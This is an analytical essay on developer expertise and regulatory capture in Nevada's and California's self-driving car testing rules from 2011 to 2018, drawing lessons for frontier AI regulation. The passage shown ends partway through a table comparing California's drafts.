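# Developer expertise and industry influence in state self-driving car testing rules, and the lessons for frontier AI regulation

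## Why regulators depend on the companies they regulate, and what capture means

Since 2011, American states have written rules for companies that test self-driving cars on public roads. The work has usually gone to departments of motor vehicles or transportation, which license drivers, register cars and maintain highways. These departments had never built self-driving cars, and Nevada's motor vehicle department, the first to take on the job, had no expertise in the technology. The companies seeking permission to test had the engineers, the software and the test logs. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows much more than the other about the matter being decided.

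The same imbalance arose in 2023, when American legislators turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In both fields, government needs what the companies know, and the companies stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from the rules. Scholars of regulation have long asked whether an agency can use an industry's knowledge without coming to serve the industry, a failure they call regulatory capture.

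A motor vehicle agency has to decide how much testing is enough. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence, through test driving alone, that its cars kill no more often than that, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. Cars that killed at the human rate would have a chance of about e^(−3), or 5 percent, of covering that distance without one. No company had logged even one percent of that distance when the first states wrote their rules. An agency therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as simulations, closed-course tests, records of small failures, and engineers' judgment, and nearly all of it comes from the company.

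### How American states regulate self-driving cars

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. Level 4 needs nobody to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, the limits its maker has set, such as a district, a top speed or fair weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

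An autonomous vehicle (AV) is one whose automated system does all of the driving in at least some conditions, which means Level 3 and up. California's 2016 draft rules drew the line in the same place, according to *Legal Landscape* (2018), a review of state law for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP). Tesla's Autopilot fell below the line because its driver must pay attention at all times. The line matters commercially because a company whose vehicles fall below it needs no AV permit.

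The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes federal safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. It does not approve new models before they go on sale. Instead, manufacturers self-certify, which means they declare that their vehicles meet the standards without the agency checking first. The agency can test cars later and order recalls. States handle driver licensing, registration, traffic law and crash investigation. Self-driving cars complicate this division because their software is vehicle equipment that does the driver's job. States approached them as a matter of regulating drivers.

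States regulate AVs mainly through permits. A testing permit lets a company try out AVs on public roads, and a deployment permit lets it offer them to the public. Most early tests had a safety driver aboard, a trained person who watches the road and takes over when needed. California's 2016 draft set out separate processes for testing with a driver, testing without one, deployment with a driver, and deployment without one. According to NCHRP, a company had to register its cars, test them first under controlled conditions, use qualified test drivers, and carry $5 million in insurance or a surety bond. It also had to certify that its testing would follow federal guidance, which made self-certification part of state permits too.

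Regulators also want to know how the tests are going, and one prominent measure, disengagements per mile, is hard to interpret. A disengagement occurs when the system or the safety driver switches off an AV's automated mode. A low rate might mean good software, but it might also mean that the company chose quiet suburban streets or told safety drivers to leave the system alone unless a crash was imminent. An agency that receives only the figure cannot tell which explanation applies.

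To make rules of this kind, an agency must publish a draft, take written comments from anyone, and answer them before it adopts the rule, a procedure known as notice and comment. Congress set this procedure for federal agencies in the Administrative Procedure Act, and states have their own versions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. It also cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments partly to protect themselves in court. A company's name in an agency's published answers is therefore weak evidence of influence, and a comparison of the rule's wording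 before and after the comment is much better evidence.

### Capture, from Stigler onward

The modern theory of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." The state can coerce people in ways no company can, and industries would like to use that power. They may want subsidies, price-fixing or handicaps for rival products. Above all, Stigler thought, they want control over who may enter the business, because otherwise they would soon have to share any cash subsidy with a growing number of newcomers. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938.

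Stigler's worked example is a state road rule. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds if a truck served one railroad station but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more, a distinction unrelated to pavement wear. Comparing all the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer and trucks therefore competed less with trains, and where the highways were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits his theory, though the condition of the highways is also a public-interest reason for a weight limit.

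Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture," which later readers attached to it. Fifty years after the article appeared, a reassessment in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses and gave the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

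In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as a process, or its result, in which rules or their enforcement are repeatedly shifted from benefiting the public to benefiting the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." A single concession would not meet this definition, nor would a bad rule that an agency arrived at on its own.

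Carpenter and Moss draw three standards of evidence from this definition. Anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to cause an appreciable part of the shift. These standards are hard to meet, and even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the case that comes closest, does not clearly meet the third.

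Much of the older evidence for capture is weak. Scholars have repeatedly quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the Commission got, the more it would lean toward the railroads' view. The letter records only what one man with a stake in the matter expected to happen. Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about Stigler's method of inferring a policy's purpose from its effects. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who argued that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

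An industry's support for a rule, or its success under it, does not show capture, even when a company helped to write the rule for its own product. The rule might favor the industry by accident or mistake, or it might serve the public and also happen to suit the industry. Carpenter, in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same volume, adds that an agency may have weighed features of the firms rationally. In self-driving car testing, the interests of the public and the developer overlap. A fatal crash harms the public and may also end the company's program, so a developer might sincerely favor a rule that requires trained safety drivers.

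Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard of proof will miss some real capture, since companies seldom write down an intention to defeat the public interest. An agency's repeated adoption of companies' proposals is a poor reason to presume capture, because an agency with no other source of knowledge would keep adopting them even if they were good.

The public interest is the weak point here because nobody can observe it directly. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. For a state testing rule, the nearest equivalent is the act that authorizes the agency to write it. California's 2012 act, for example, required the Department of Motor Vehicles to adopt the regulations necessary to ensure that AVs operate safely. That is only a rough standard, since people who agree that AVs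 should operate safely can still differ a great deal about how much risk a test on a public street may carry.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They suspect that some weak capture is nearly everywhere. They also distinguish the entry barriers that worried Stigler from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules made weaker or cheaper, or get an agency to stop enforcing them. Both could occur in AV rules. A developer might press for fewer reporting duties, and a rich developer might welcome the $5 million insurance requirement because it can afford it more easily than a start-up can.

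### Influence without a bargain

In Stigler's account, industries get their way through votes and money. Two later accounts describe how a company's knowledge could have a similar effect without any payment. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines federal pollution and toxics rules. Information capture is control over a rule gained through the volume or technical difficulty of the information a company supplies. It starts with an agency's duty to consider everything that anyone submits. An appeals court limits the pages and even the font size of a brief, but an agency has no such protection. Companies can send memoranda, follow-up letters, comments on the comments and petitions to reconsider. Each addition makes taking part more expensive and the issue harder to explain to the donors who pay for public-interest groups, and those groups eventually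 drop out. The agency then faces one well-informed party that can threaten to sue, and that party wins at least some of the remaining points because nobody else can contest them.

Wagner holds that information capture can thrive even when agency staff are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant companies have no plan to manipulate anyone. Evidence from written comments alone is less alarming. Tran and colleagues analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. But citations measure only part of what Wagner describes, because a comment can be hard to understand without citing anything, and much persuasion happens in meetings and calls.

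In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, American bank regulators loosened one constraint on banks after another, and many officials apparently did so because they believed that deregulation was good for the country. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) calls the likely process cultural capture, in which regulators come to see a problem as the industry sees it through shared background, status or contact, without any bargain. He proposes three channels: people trust members of their own group more readily, defer to people of higher standing even when the standing is irrelevant, and pick up views from those they meet socially.

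Most of Kwak's support for the mechanism comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers gave players a trivia quiz and labeled some of them "stars." The stars then received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were in effect random. Regulators may not behave like players in a bargaining game, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. For self-driving cars, deference to status seems more likely than loyalty based on shared identity when the company is one of the best-known technology companies in the world. State motor vehicle officials and robotics engineers rarely share schools or careers the way bank examiners and bankers do.

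These accounts do not fully fit Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent. If a company floods an agency with detail only because its lawyers are thorough, Wagner would call it information capture, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture at all. Kwak acknowledges that his term covers cases outside their definition. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for choosing remedies. A ban on gifts, or a waiting period before an official may join a regulated company, does not help an agency that cannot understand the information companies send it, but having engineers on its own staff might.

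### What an interested expert's advice is worth

A small model from economics can be used to work out how much an agency should rely on a company that knows the right answer but would prefer a different one. Suppose the right strictness of a testing rule is a number from 0 (very lax) to 1 (very strict), and all values are equally likely before anyone investigates. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it sets and the right value. The developer knows the right value exactly and always wants a rule 0.1 laxer. This difference of 0.1 is the developer's bias.

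A regulator with no information does best to set the rule at 0.5. Its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Suppose the developer now gives advice that the regulator cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then acts. Precise advice is not credible in this model when the two want different outcomes. If the right value is 0.6, for example, the developer wants 0.5. If the regulator takes numbers at face value, the developer reports 0.5. If the regulator learns to add 0.1, the developer reports 0.4, and so on, until the numbers mean nothing. The sender can in effect reveal only which interval the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there are two intervals, so the developer can credibly say only "low" or "high."

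The boundary between "low" and "high" lies at 0.7. On hearing "low" the regulator sets the rule at 0.35, the middle of the interval from 0 to 0.7, and on hearing "high" it sets 0.85. A developer whose right value is exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from either rule, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 0.7 it prefers "low" and above 0.7 it prefers "high," so it reports honestly. A third word would not work because each interval has to be longer than the next stricter one by four times the bias, here 0.4, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1. The expected loss with two words is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. Advice has cut the loss by more than half, but "low" covers a wide range, so if the right value is 0.65, the regulator still sets the rule at 0.35.

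The regulator could also let the developer decide, which is roughly what self-certification against a loosely worded standard amounts to. The rule is then always 0.1 too lax, and the loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, a third of the loss under advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than handing over the decision entirely, unless the conflict is extreme.

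These results depend on the size of the bias, though. If the developer wants a rule 0.4 laxer, letting it decide produces a loss of 0.16, about twice the loss when the regulator decides without information. If the developer can't go below 0 on the scale, the loss is about 0.117, which is still worse than deciding without information. The developer's advice is also worthless, because no message is credible with so large a bias. Without the limit at 0, letting the developer decide and deciding without information produce equal losses when the bias is the square root of 1/12, about 0.29.

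A regulator can also make its own estimate. If the estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of s, acting on it gives an expected loss of s squared. Acting on the estimate is therefore better than letting the developer decide whenever s is smaller than the developer's bias. If that bias is 0.1, it is also better than relying on advice the regulator cannot verify whenever s is below about 0.18. The regulator can therefore gain from measuring even if it knows less than the company.

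| How the regulator arrives at the rule | Expected loss, bias 0.1 | Expected loss, bias 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Unverifiable advice from the developer | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The developer decides | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Own estimate, standard error 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for leaving the decision with developers, because agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules would need, and large incumbents are likely to shape whatever rules emerge. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud. In the example, the prospect of paying for a crash shrinks the developer's bias, and if the bias is small enough, little is lost by letting the developer decide. That argument is reasonable where damages are large and certain. It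 seems weaker for a start-up with few assets to lose, or for a company that thinks the first firm to market will take most of the business. Carpenter and Moss would caution against concluding that governments should not regulate because regulators get captured, since the industry may want there to be no rules.

The most important thing the model leaves out is that the regulator does not know the developer's bias, and may not know its direction. A developer that is ahead of its rivals might want a rule that is too strict, for the reasons Stigler gave, so an agency that discounts every request for leniency could still set the wrong rule. The developer does not know the right answer either. In 2011 nobody knew how many test miles were enough, and if the developer's judgment has the same kind of error as the regulator's, the square of that error adds to the loss from letting it decide. Real rules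 also have many parts, and a company may agree with the state about insurance but disagree seriously about crash reports, which makes its advice good on the first and poor on the second. The figures of 0.1 and 0.4 are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured such quantities for a car company.

Verification matters more than any of these refinements. Economists distinguish advice that the listener cannot check from information that the speaker can withhold but not falsify, a division that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work from the early 1980s. If developers can withhold their test records but not forge them, a company with good records has a strong reason to show them. The regulator can then reasonably treat silence as a bad sign, which pushes companies with middling records to disclose as well. This works only if the regulator knows which records exist and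 can tell good ones from bad, so the agency still needs some expertise of its own.

### Four questions to ask of a rule

To apply these theories to a specific regulation, it helps to ask what the draft said, who asked for the change, who opposed it, and whether the regulator could check the claim.

Showing a shift in policy requires a baseline, which the draft rule provides. The draft is an imperfect baseline because a company may have helped write it. In that case, an earlier statute or an agency's internal proposal is a better starting point. Asking who wanted the change helps establish action and intent. A seat on an advisory panel shows only that a company was present, while a letter requesting particular wording, followed by a final rule with that wording, is much stronger evidence. Even then, a disability group or a city may have made the same request, and the agency may have agreed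 with them.

Because of Wagner's mechanism, it matters whether anyone argued against the companies. If consumer groups, police or insurers did, the agency at least heard a second account of the facts. From outside, information capture would look like these groups taking part at first, then no longer contributing as the documents grew more technical.

An agency can check a company's report of 10,000 miles without a disengagement if it can get the logs, the routes and the instructions to the safety drivers, but it can't check a company's warning that a rule will make it move its test program to another state until the company has either left or stayed.

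## Google and the first state laws in Nevada and California, 2011 to 2012

By January 2011 Google had driven its self-driving cars more than 100,000 miles on California roads, with a safety driver behind the wheel and little publicity. It was unclear whether this was legal. *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Associated Press, 2014), the fullest account of what followed, describes driverless cars as almost certainly illegal in the United States at the time. *Navigating the Policy Landscape to Bring Autonomous Vehicle Legislation to Your State* (Gosselin, 2015) found no categorical ban, relying on a survey of state laws by Bryant Walker Smith, a Stanford fellow who taught the law of self-driving cars. California's legislature took Smith's view in 2012, stating in its own act that the state did not prohibit autonomous vehicles.

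Google could therefore probably have gone on testing without any new law. It asked to be regulated because it worried that, if a serious crash came first, lawmakers might pass a bad law that set the technology back years. Supporters of California's bill also argued that investors needed to know the finished cars would be legal to drive there, according to *Bill Analysis*, a report for a California Senate committee (Cornwell, 2012).

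### Nevada's bill

Google got the idea of starting in Nevada from David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator. In January 2011, he met Anthony Levandowski, one of the leaders of Google's car project, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. Goldwater advised against starting in California, where the politics could be contentious, and suggested Nevada, a smaller state whose legislature preferred light regulation. Google hired him, and by February 22 he was attending a state Senate transportation hearing on the company's behalf, according to an attendance list (Nevada Legislature, 2011).

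Assembly Bill 511 combined a request about AVs with an unrelated one about parking for electric cars, which a lobbyist for General Motors presented. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record Goldwater's presentation of the AV half on April 7. He asked members to imagine a car that would drop them at the door and then park itself, and he promised economic development at no expense to the state. One member asked whether anyone was committing to develop the technology in Nevada. Goldwater answered that it was hard to commit to being anywhere, but that companies would move to places with laws ready for them.

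Another member asked how far the car could go by itself, and Goldwater said it could go as far as the satellites could map. Nobody corrected him, although positioning satellites tell a car where it is and don't make maps, and he had said a few minutes earlier that the car needed detailed maps. Members asked sensible questions about insurance and about who would organize the testing, but none asked how often the safety drivers had to take over. Nobody spoke against the bill.

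The only substantive change to the AV half of the bill came from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The draft created a new class of driver's license. Troy Dillard, the department's deputy director, spoke with Goldwater and then proposed an endorsement on the ordinary license instead, with a start date of March 1, 2012, so that the department would not need extra money. The committee accepted this a week later without debate, Nevada Legislature minutes show. The bill passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1, according to LegiScan's *NV AB511* (2011), and became law in June.

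The Associated Press credits the bill's passage to the test rides that Google gave the governor and other officials. But the Las Vegas Review-Journal dates the governor's ride to July, after the bill had become law, so that ride can't explain his signature. The Associated Press also reports that the bill moved too fast for carmakers to influence it. At least one carmaker, though, had its own lobbyist presenting the other half of the same bill, and that lobbyist could have objected but did not.

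Few outsiders seem to have known that Google was lobbying for the legislation. In April, a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011) welcomed the bill but called its definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear and even circular, since it might cover a Lexus that could park itself. The commenter guessed that a newspaper article about Google's cars had prompted the legislation. In May, the *New York Times* reported that Google was quietly lobbying for two bills, and that the proposals would let people text behind the wheel of a self-driving car (Stanford CIS, *Google Lobbies Nevada To Allow Driverless Cars*).

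### Writing Nevada's rules

The act authorized the cars and left the DMV to work out the conditions. The department's director, Bruce Breslow, had been fascinated by driverless cars since he saw an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. He needed about $200,000 to research and write the rules, and he shelved other projects so that he would not have to ask the legislature for the money. His staff, who had several months to regulate a technology they did not know, panicked at first.

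Google sent David Estrada, legal director of its experimental projects division, Google X, from San Francisco to Carson City for drafting meetings that the DMV hosted. Other companies also attended. Smith described one session where auto industry representatives made suggestions and Google, rather than the DMV, replied. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he told the Associated Press. It seemed to him that both Google and the department felt the rules were theirs.

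Wagner's account of information capture only partly fits this episode. In her account, the other parties drop out because they can't afford to continue. Carmakers could easily afford a trip to Carson City, and they took part, but they found a competitor answering on the regulator's behalf. Cultural capture also fits poorly, at least for Breslow, whose enthusiasm predated Google by decades.

The best evidence that Google changed the content of the regulations comes from Breslow, who credited Estrada with suggestions that made them far shorter and less onerous than they would otherwise have been. A regulator has little reason to invent this. But he was comparing the rules with a version that might never have existed, and he did not specify in his account which requirements Estrada talked the department out of. They may have been pointless ones written by people who did not understand the cars,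 or useful ones that Google found expensive.

In November 2012, Breslow, Dillard, Estrada and Marilyn Dondero Loop, who chaired the Assembly committee, gave a public oral history of the Nevada law, recorded in *How an (Autonomous Driving) Bill Becomes Law* (Smith, 2012). They had made the law and the rules and had reason to be proud of the result. The listed speakers included nobody from a carmaker, an insurer or a consumer group.

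A commission of Nevada legislators approved the rules in February 2012, and they took effect on March 1. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *The Wild West Era of Autonomous Vehicles is Over* (2017), an applicant had to document 10,000 miles of autonomous testing and submit a detailed safety plan and a plan for hiring and training test drivers. Google had already driven ten times that distance, so the mileage requirement did not hinder it but could have kept a newcomer out. A DMV review committee approved Google's application in May 2012 and gave its Toyota Prius a red license plate with an infinity symbol.

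Levandowski had helped bring about Nevada's testing rules, but in 2016 his new company, Otto, filmed a self-driving truck on a Nevada freeway without a test license. Otto went ahead even though a DMV official had warned that the company had no authorization and that competitors would want to know why it was getting special treatment.

### California's SB 1298

Google turned next to California, its home state. In January 2012 it met with Alex Padilla, a state senator with an engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who agreed to sponsor a bill. In March Padilla rode to his news conference in the driver's seat of a Google car, with Levandowski beside him. Padilla later said that Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues, because nobody in Sacramento wanted a flagship company to take its jobs elsewhere.

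The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), as Padilla introduced it in February, would have required the California Highway Patrol to adopt safety standards for AVs. In April Padilla amended the bill so that manufacturers would certify their cars themselves and the Highway Patrol could only recommend further requirements to the legislature. Google was on record in support by then, but no document shows that it asked for the change. Cornwell noticed that the bill did not name the body that would receive the certificates.

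| Version of SB 1298 (2012) | Who sets further safety standards | Cars with nobody in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | No agency; the Highway Patrol may recommend some to the legislature | Legal once the manufacturer certifies the technology |
| June 19 | The DMV may adopt rules | Illegal until federal or state standards exist, or until 2017 at the latest |
| August 20 | The DMV must adopt rules, with testing standards from the Highway Patrol, the University of California or another expert body | Illegal until the DMV approves an application |
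| Enacted | The DMV must adopt rules, and may consult those bodies | Illegal until the DMV approves an application |

The April version also required 10,000 miles of prior road testing, the same figure as in Nevada. Cornwell pointed out that once the bill became law, a new company would have no legal way to drive those miles in California. The requirement would have reserved testing for firms that had started early, the kind of entry barrier Stigler had in mind. Cornwell could find this problem by reading the bill closely, without knowing anything about robotics. The enacted law has no mileage requirement.

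In the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012), Howard Posner argued that testing with drivers at the wheel would prepare the public for driverless cars, and that a future legislature could authorize them once somebody had shown they were safe. He recommended removing every provision that might allow driverless operation. Padilla refused to remove them, Posner recalled, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that." Padilla has said that his office made the decisions and always had the final say. Posner was inferring Google's position from Padilla's, and no letter or email shows whether he was right.

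Posner did not get his deletion, but he got some concessions. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2012), requires the DMV to hold public hearings on any driverless rule and to notify the legislature of each driverless application. Approval cannot take effect until 180 days after the company applies, which would give legislators time to step in. The DMV can also require a driver. The enacted text is stricter in one respect than the June version, whose ban would have lapsed in 2017 even if no agency had written standards.

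His other recommendations had mixed success. He wrote that a manufacturer's certificate that it had tested on public roads gave "no assurance that the technology is in any way safe or effective," and he wanted an independent body to develop the standards and evaluate the results. California's August 20 bill text partly did this by requiring outside experts to develop any testing standards, but amendments four days later only allowed the DMV to consult them. The same amendments also strengthened the DMV's position. The August 20 text required it to approve an application after verifying that the company had submitted test results demonstrating safety, while the final text requires the company to satisfy the department that the cars are safe.

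Privacy advocates wanted companies to collect only the data a car needed to operate. Posner doubted this would work because it was unclear how a manufacturer would determine which data were necessary. He proposed disclosure to buyers instead, and the legislature adopted his proposal. The information asymmetry seems to have shaped the text directly here, since the committee had no definition of necessary data of its own to offer, and the result suited any company that wanted to collect a lot of data.

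The longest fight was over liability. Carmakers feared that if Google fitted its equipment to one of their cars and the car crashed, the victims would sue them too. Courts often hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable alterations. The August 7 version of the bill offered some protection by declaring that the act did not make such conversions "reasonably foreseeable" to the original manufacturer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Bill Analysis* (2012). A carmaker that had helped with the conversion would still have been liable under existing law. Trial lawyers, a powerful group in California, lobbied to keep carmakers exposed to these lawsuits, and the clause was gone by August 24.

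The carmakers' loss was limited. Posner wrote in the California State Assembly's *Bill Analysis* (2012) that courts could read existing law as already protecting carmakers, and that the parties had failed to agree on wording. The Assembly accepted the August 24 amendments by 51 to 25 and passed the bill 74 to 2 four days later, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Governor Jerry Brown signed it at Google's headquarters on September 25. The DMV had until January 1, 2015, to write its rules.

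### The emails with federal regulators

Google was also talking to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose engineers might have given the states a second opinion. Tech Transparency Project's *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars* presents emails between the two. NHTSA first hosted the car team for two days of confidential meetings in October 2011. In January 2012 Levandowski sent the agency's deputy director, Ron Medford, an update on bills in Hawaii and Florida, and a Google lobbyist offered NHTSA's chief counsel contacts at Florida's motor vehicle department. Medford told the head of Google's engineering team to call him directly at any time, and suggested more regular communication as issues with California progressed. Medford went to work for Google soon afterward.

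The group that published the emails campaigns against Google, and its account needs checking. For instance, it describes California's 2012 law as requiring a licensed driver who could take over, but the act requires one only during testing and directs the DMV to write standards for cars "with or without the presence of a driver." The quoted emails show easy access and offers of introductions, but they do not show a federal official asking a state to change a particular provision. They are therefore evidence of a close relationship but weak evidence of influence over the text of any state's law.

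### What Google's knowledge changed

Google's expertise best explains the details of Nevada's rules. The DMV had to draft them quickly on a subject it did not understand, and its director said they were shorter and lighter because of Google's suggestions. Carmakers were there to dispute Google's claims, but the DMV had little means of judging who was right. It could ask an applicant to document 10,000 miles, but the applicant supplied the documents, and a mileage total shows little about safety.

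Expertise explains much less about why either law passed. Goldwater's presentation contained almost no technical information, and some of it was wrong. Legislators heard about jobs, convenience and the chance to be first, and in California about the roughly 2,700 people a year who died on the state's roads. Disability groups supported the California bill because it promised mobility to people who could not drive. Speed helped in Nevada, where organized opposition never formed. The promise of jobs was the weakest argument. By the end of 2011 Google's attention had moved to California. In 2015 Goldwater told the Las Vegas Sun that the law had had a tremendous economic impact, but he went on to describe its effect on Nevada's reputation with technology companies.

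In California, expertise did not reliably bring success. The carmakers knew more about building cars than anyone else involved, but they lost the clause they cared about most to trial lawyers, whose advantage was political. Google did well, but the record does not show that it dictated the bill. The final text included more agency control than the April version, and committee staff prompted several of the changes.

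Google's defenders reasonably answer the charge of capture by arguing that the rules would have been worse informed, or would not have existed, without the company. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said that very few people deeply understood the technology and that policymakers needed information to make good decisions. Before SB 1298, Google could test in California without an AV permit or special insurance. Afterward, every tester needed $5 million in coverage and a driver ready to take over, and a company that wanted to go beyond testing had to install a recorder that saved the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Google's influence was at most weak capture, since the public was probably better off with the law.

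The reply is stronger for the existence of the laws than for their contents, because Google was not the only source of knowledge. Smith attended at least one of Nevada's drafting sessions, and California had a transportation research institute at its own university. Posner proposed having that institute or the Highway Patrol evaluate the companies' test results, and the legislature had his proposal in writing two months before it passed the bill.

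## California writes its testing rules, 2013 to 2018

SB 1298 gave California's DMV a little over two years to write rules for testing self-driving cars and offering them to the public. The department knew no more about the technology than Nevada's DMV had. It met with carmakers, suppliers and other agencies, but it also hired California PATH (Partners for Advanced Transportation Technology), a research program at the University of California, Berkeley, that had worked on automated vehicles since 1986. If companies shape rules because nobody else understands the technology, a state that gets its expertise elsewhere should end up with different rules.

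### The contract with PATH

*Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* (Nowakowski and Shladover, 2014), by two of the six PATH experts on the project, described the DMV's difficulties. The DMV had no history of technology-intensive work and now had to regulate some of the most complicated systems in the world. It was entering a field that had long belonged to the federal government. It had to encourage California's industry without exposing travelers to immature technology, and it had no technical standards as a baseline for acceptable safety.

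The lack of standards caused the most trouble later. There were no federal safety standards for automated driving, and the engineering associations had not written voluntary ones. The carmakers' existing standard for handling internal faults, ISO 26262, assumed that a driver was always available as a backup. Nowakowski and Shladover also distinguished a car's competency, which is how well it handles the road, from its functional safety, which is how well it handles its own failures. A regulator might confuse the two, but a car could be good at one and bad at the other, and there was no agreed test for either in a car without a driver.

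In the summer of 2013, PATH held a half-day workshop that almost 200 people attended. Its researchers then visited developers in the Bay Area and assembled a panel of industry experts to comment on best practices and possible rules. Much of what PATH knew about current testing therefore came from the companies too. But its staff had built automated cars themselves, including eight that drove in close formation on a San Diego freeway in 1997, so they could judge what the companies told them.

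PATH's main advice was to expect the technology to fail during tests. Safety would depend on the test driver and the vehicle together, so the state should look at how a company chose and trained its drivers and how it wrote and followed its safety procedures. PATH found these elements in the manufacturers' own testing programs, but the programs varied too much for a single rule, so it recommended that the DMV review applications case by case.

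The DMV published draft testing rules in November 2013, held a hearing in January 2014 and adopted the rules in May. They took effect on September 16, 2014. Beyond the statute's requirements, companies had to file a permit application that described their training program and listed their test drivers and vehicles. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a test driver could have no more than one violation point on their license and no drunk-driving offense in the previous ten years. These requirements closely match PATH's advice. They also match what careful manufacturers were already doing, so the rules probably constrained careless companies more than the ones PATH had visited.

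Reviewing applications case by case requires expertise for each one, and PATH's contract did not give DMV staff engineering expertise. The department allowed itself ten days to review a testing application. When it raised the application fee from $150 to $3,600 in 2017, it published the calculation in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017). It expected to spend about $216,000 on 60 testing permits, including $159,000 for staff, enough to pay one or two people.

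PATH had its own industry ties. The newsletter that carried Nowakowski and Shladover's article also described a Hyundai research center at Berkeley, Nissan-sponsored research on cruise control, a truck project with Volvo, and a planned partnership with the suppliers Valeo and Safran and the carmaker PSA. In the 1990s, PATH had done about a quarter of the work in a federal research consortium led by General Motors. PATH would have known less without such contacts, and the record contains no evidence that a sponsor changed PATH's advice. But the partners were mostly established carmakers and suppliers, whose interests sometimes differed from Google's.

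Shladover's later views give some support to the idea of cultural capture, though he did not simply repeat the industry's positions. In *Connected and Automated Vehicle Policy Development for California*, Shladover (2017) warned that other states were courting companies away from a "sleeping giant," and urged California to invest in test facilities and allow tests of heavy trucks. But he also warned that lenient rules could let immature systems injure or kill people. He thought it was not yet possible to determine how safe a given system was, and he left open whether the developer, a government agency or an independent body should certify it.

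### Six drafts

The rules for public use took far longer than the statute allowed. The DMV published a first draft in December 2015, a second in September 2016, a formal proposal in March 2017 and revisions in October and November 2017. The final rules, approved in February 2018, covered both driverless testing and deployment. Including the 2013 testing draft, there are six drafts to compare. The DMV also published reasons for many of its choices, which are missing from Nevada's account of its drafting.

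| Provision | Earlier text | Rules of 2018 | Who wanted the change | DMV's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement report | Annual since 2014; four new details proposed in March 2017 | Annual report kept; two of the new details and the driver's reaction time dropped | Developers | Some details called for speculation or were hard to measure |
| Licensed driver in cars for the public | Required in December 2015 | Not required if the car can drive itself without one | Google and other developers | The technology had advanced and could provide mobility |
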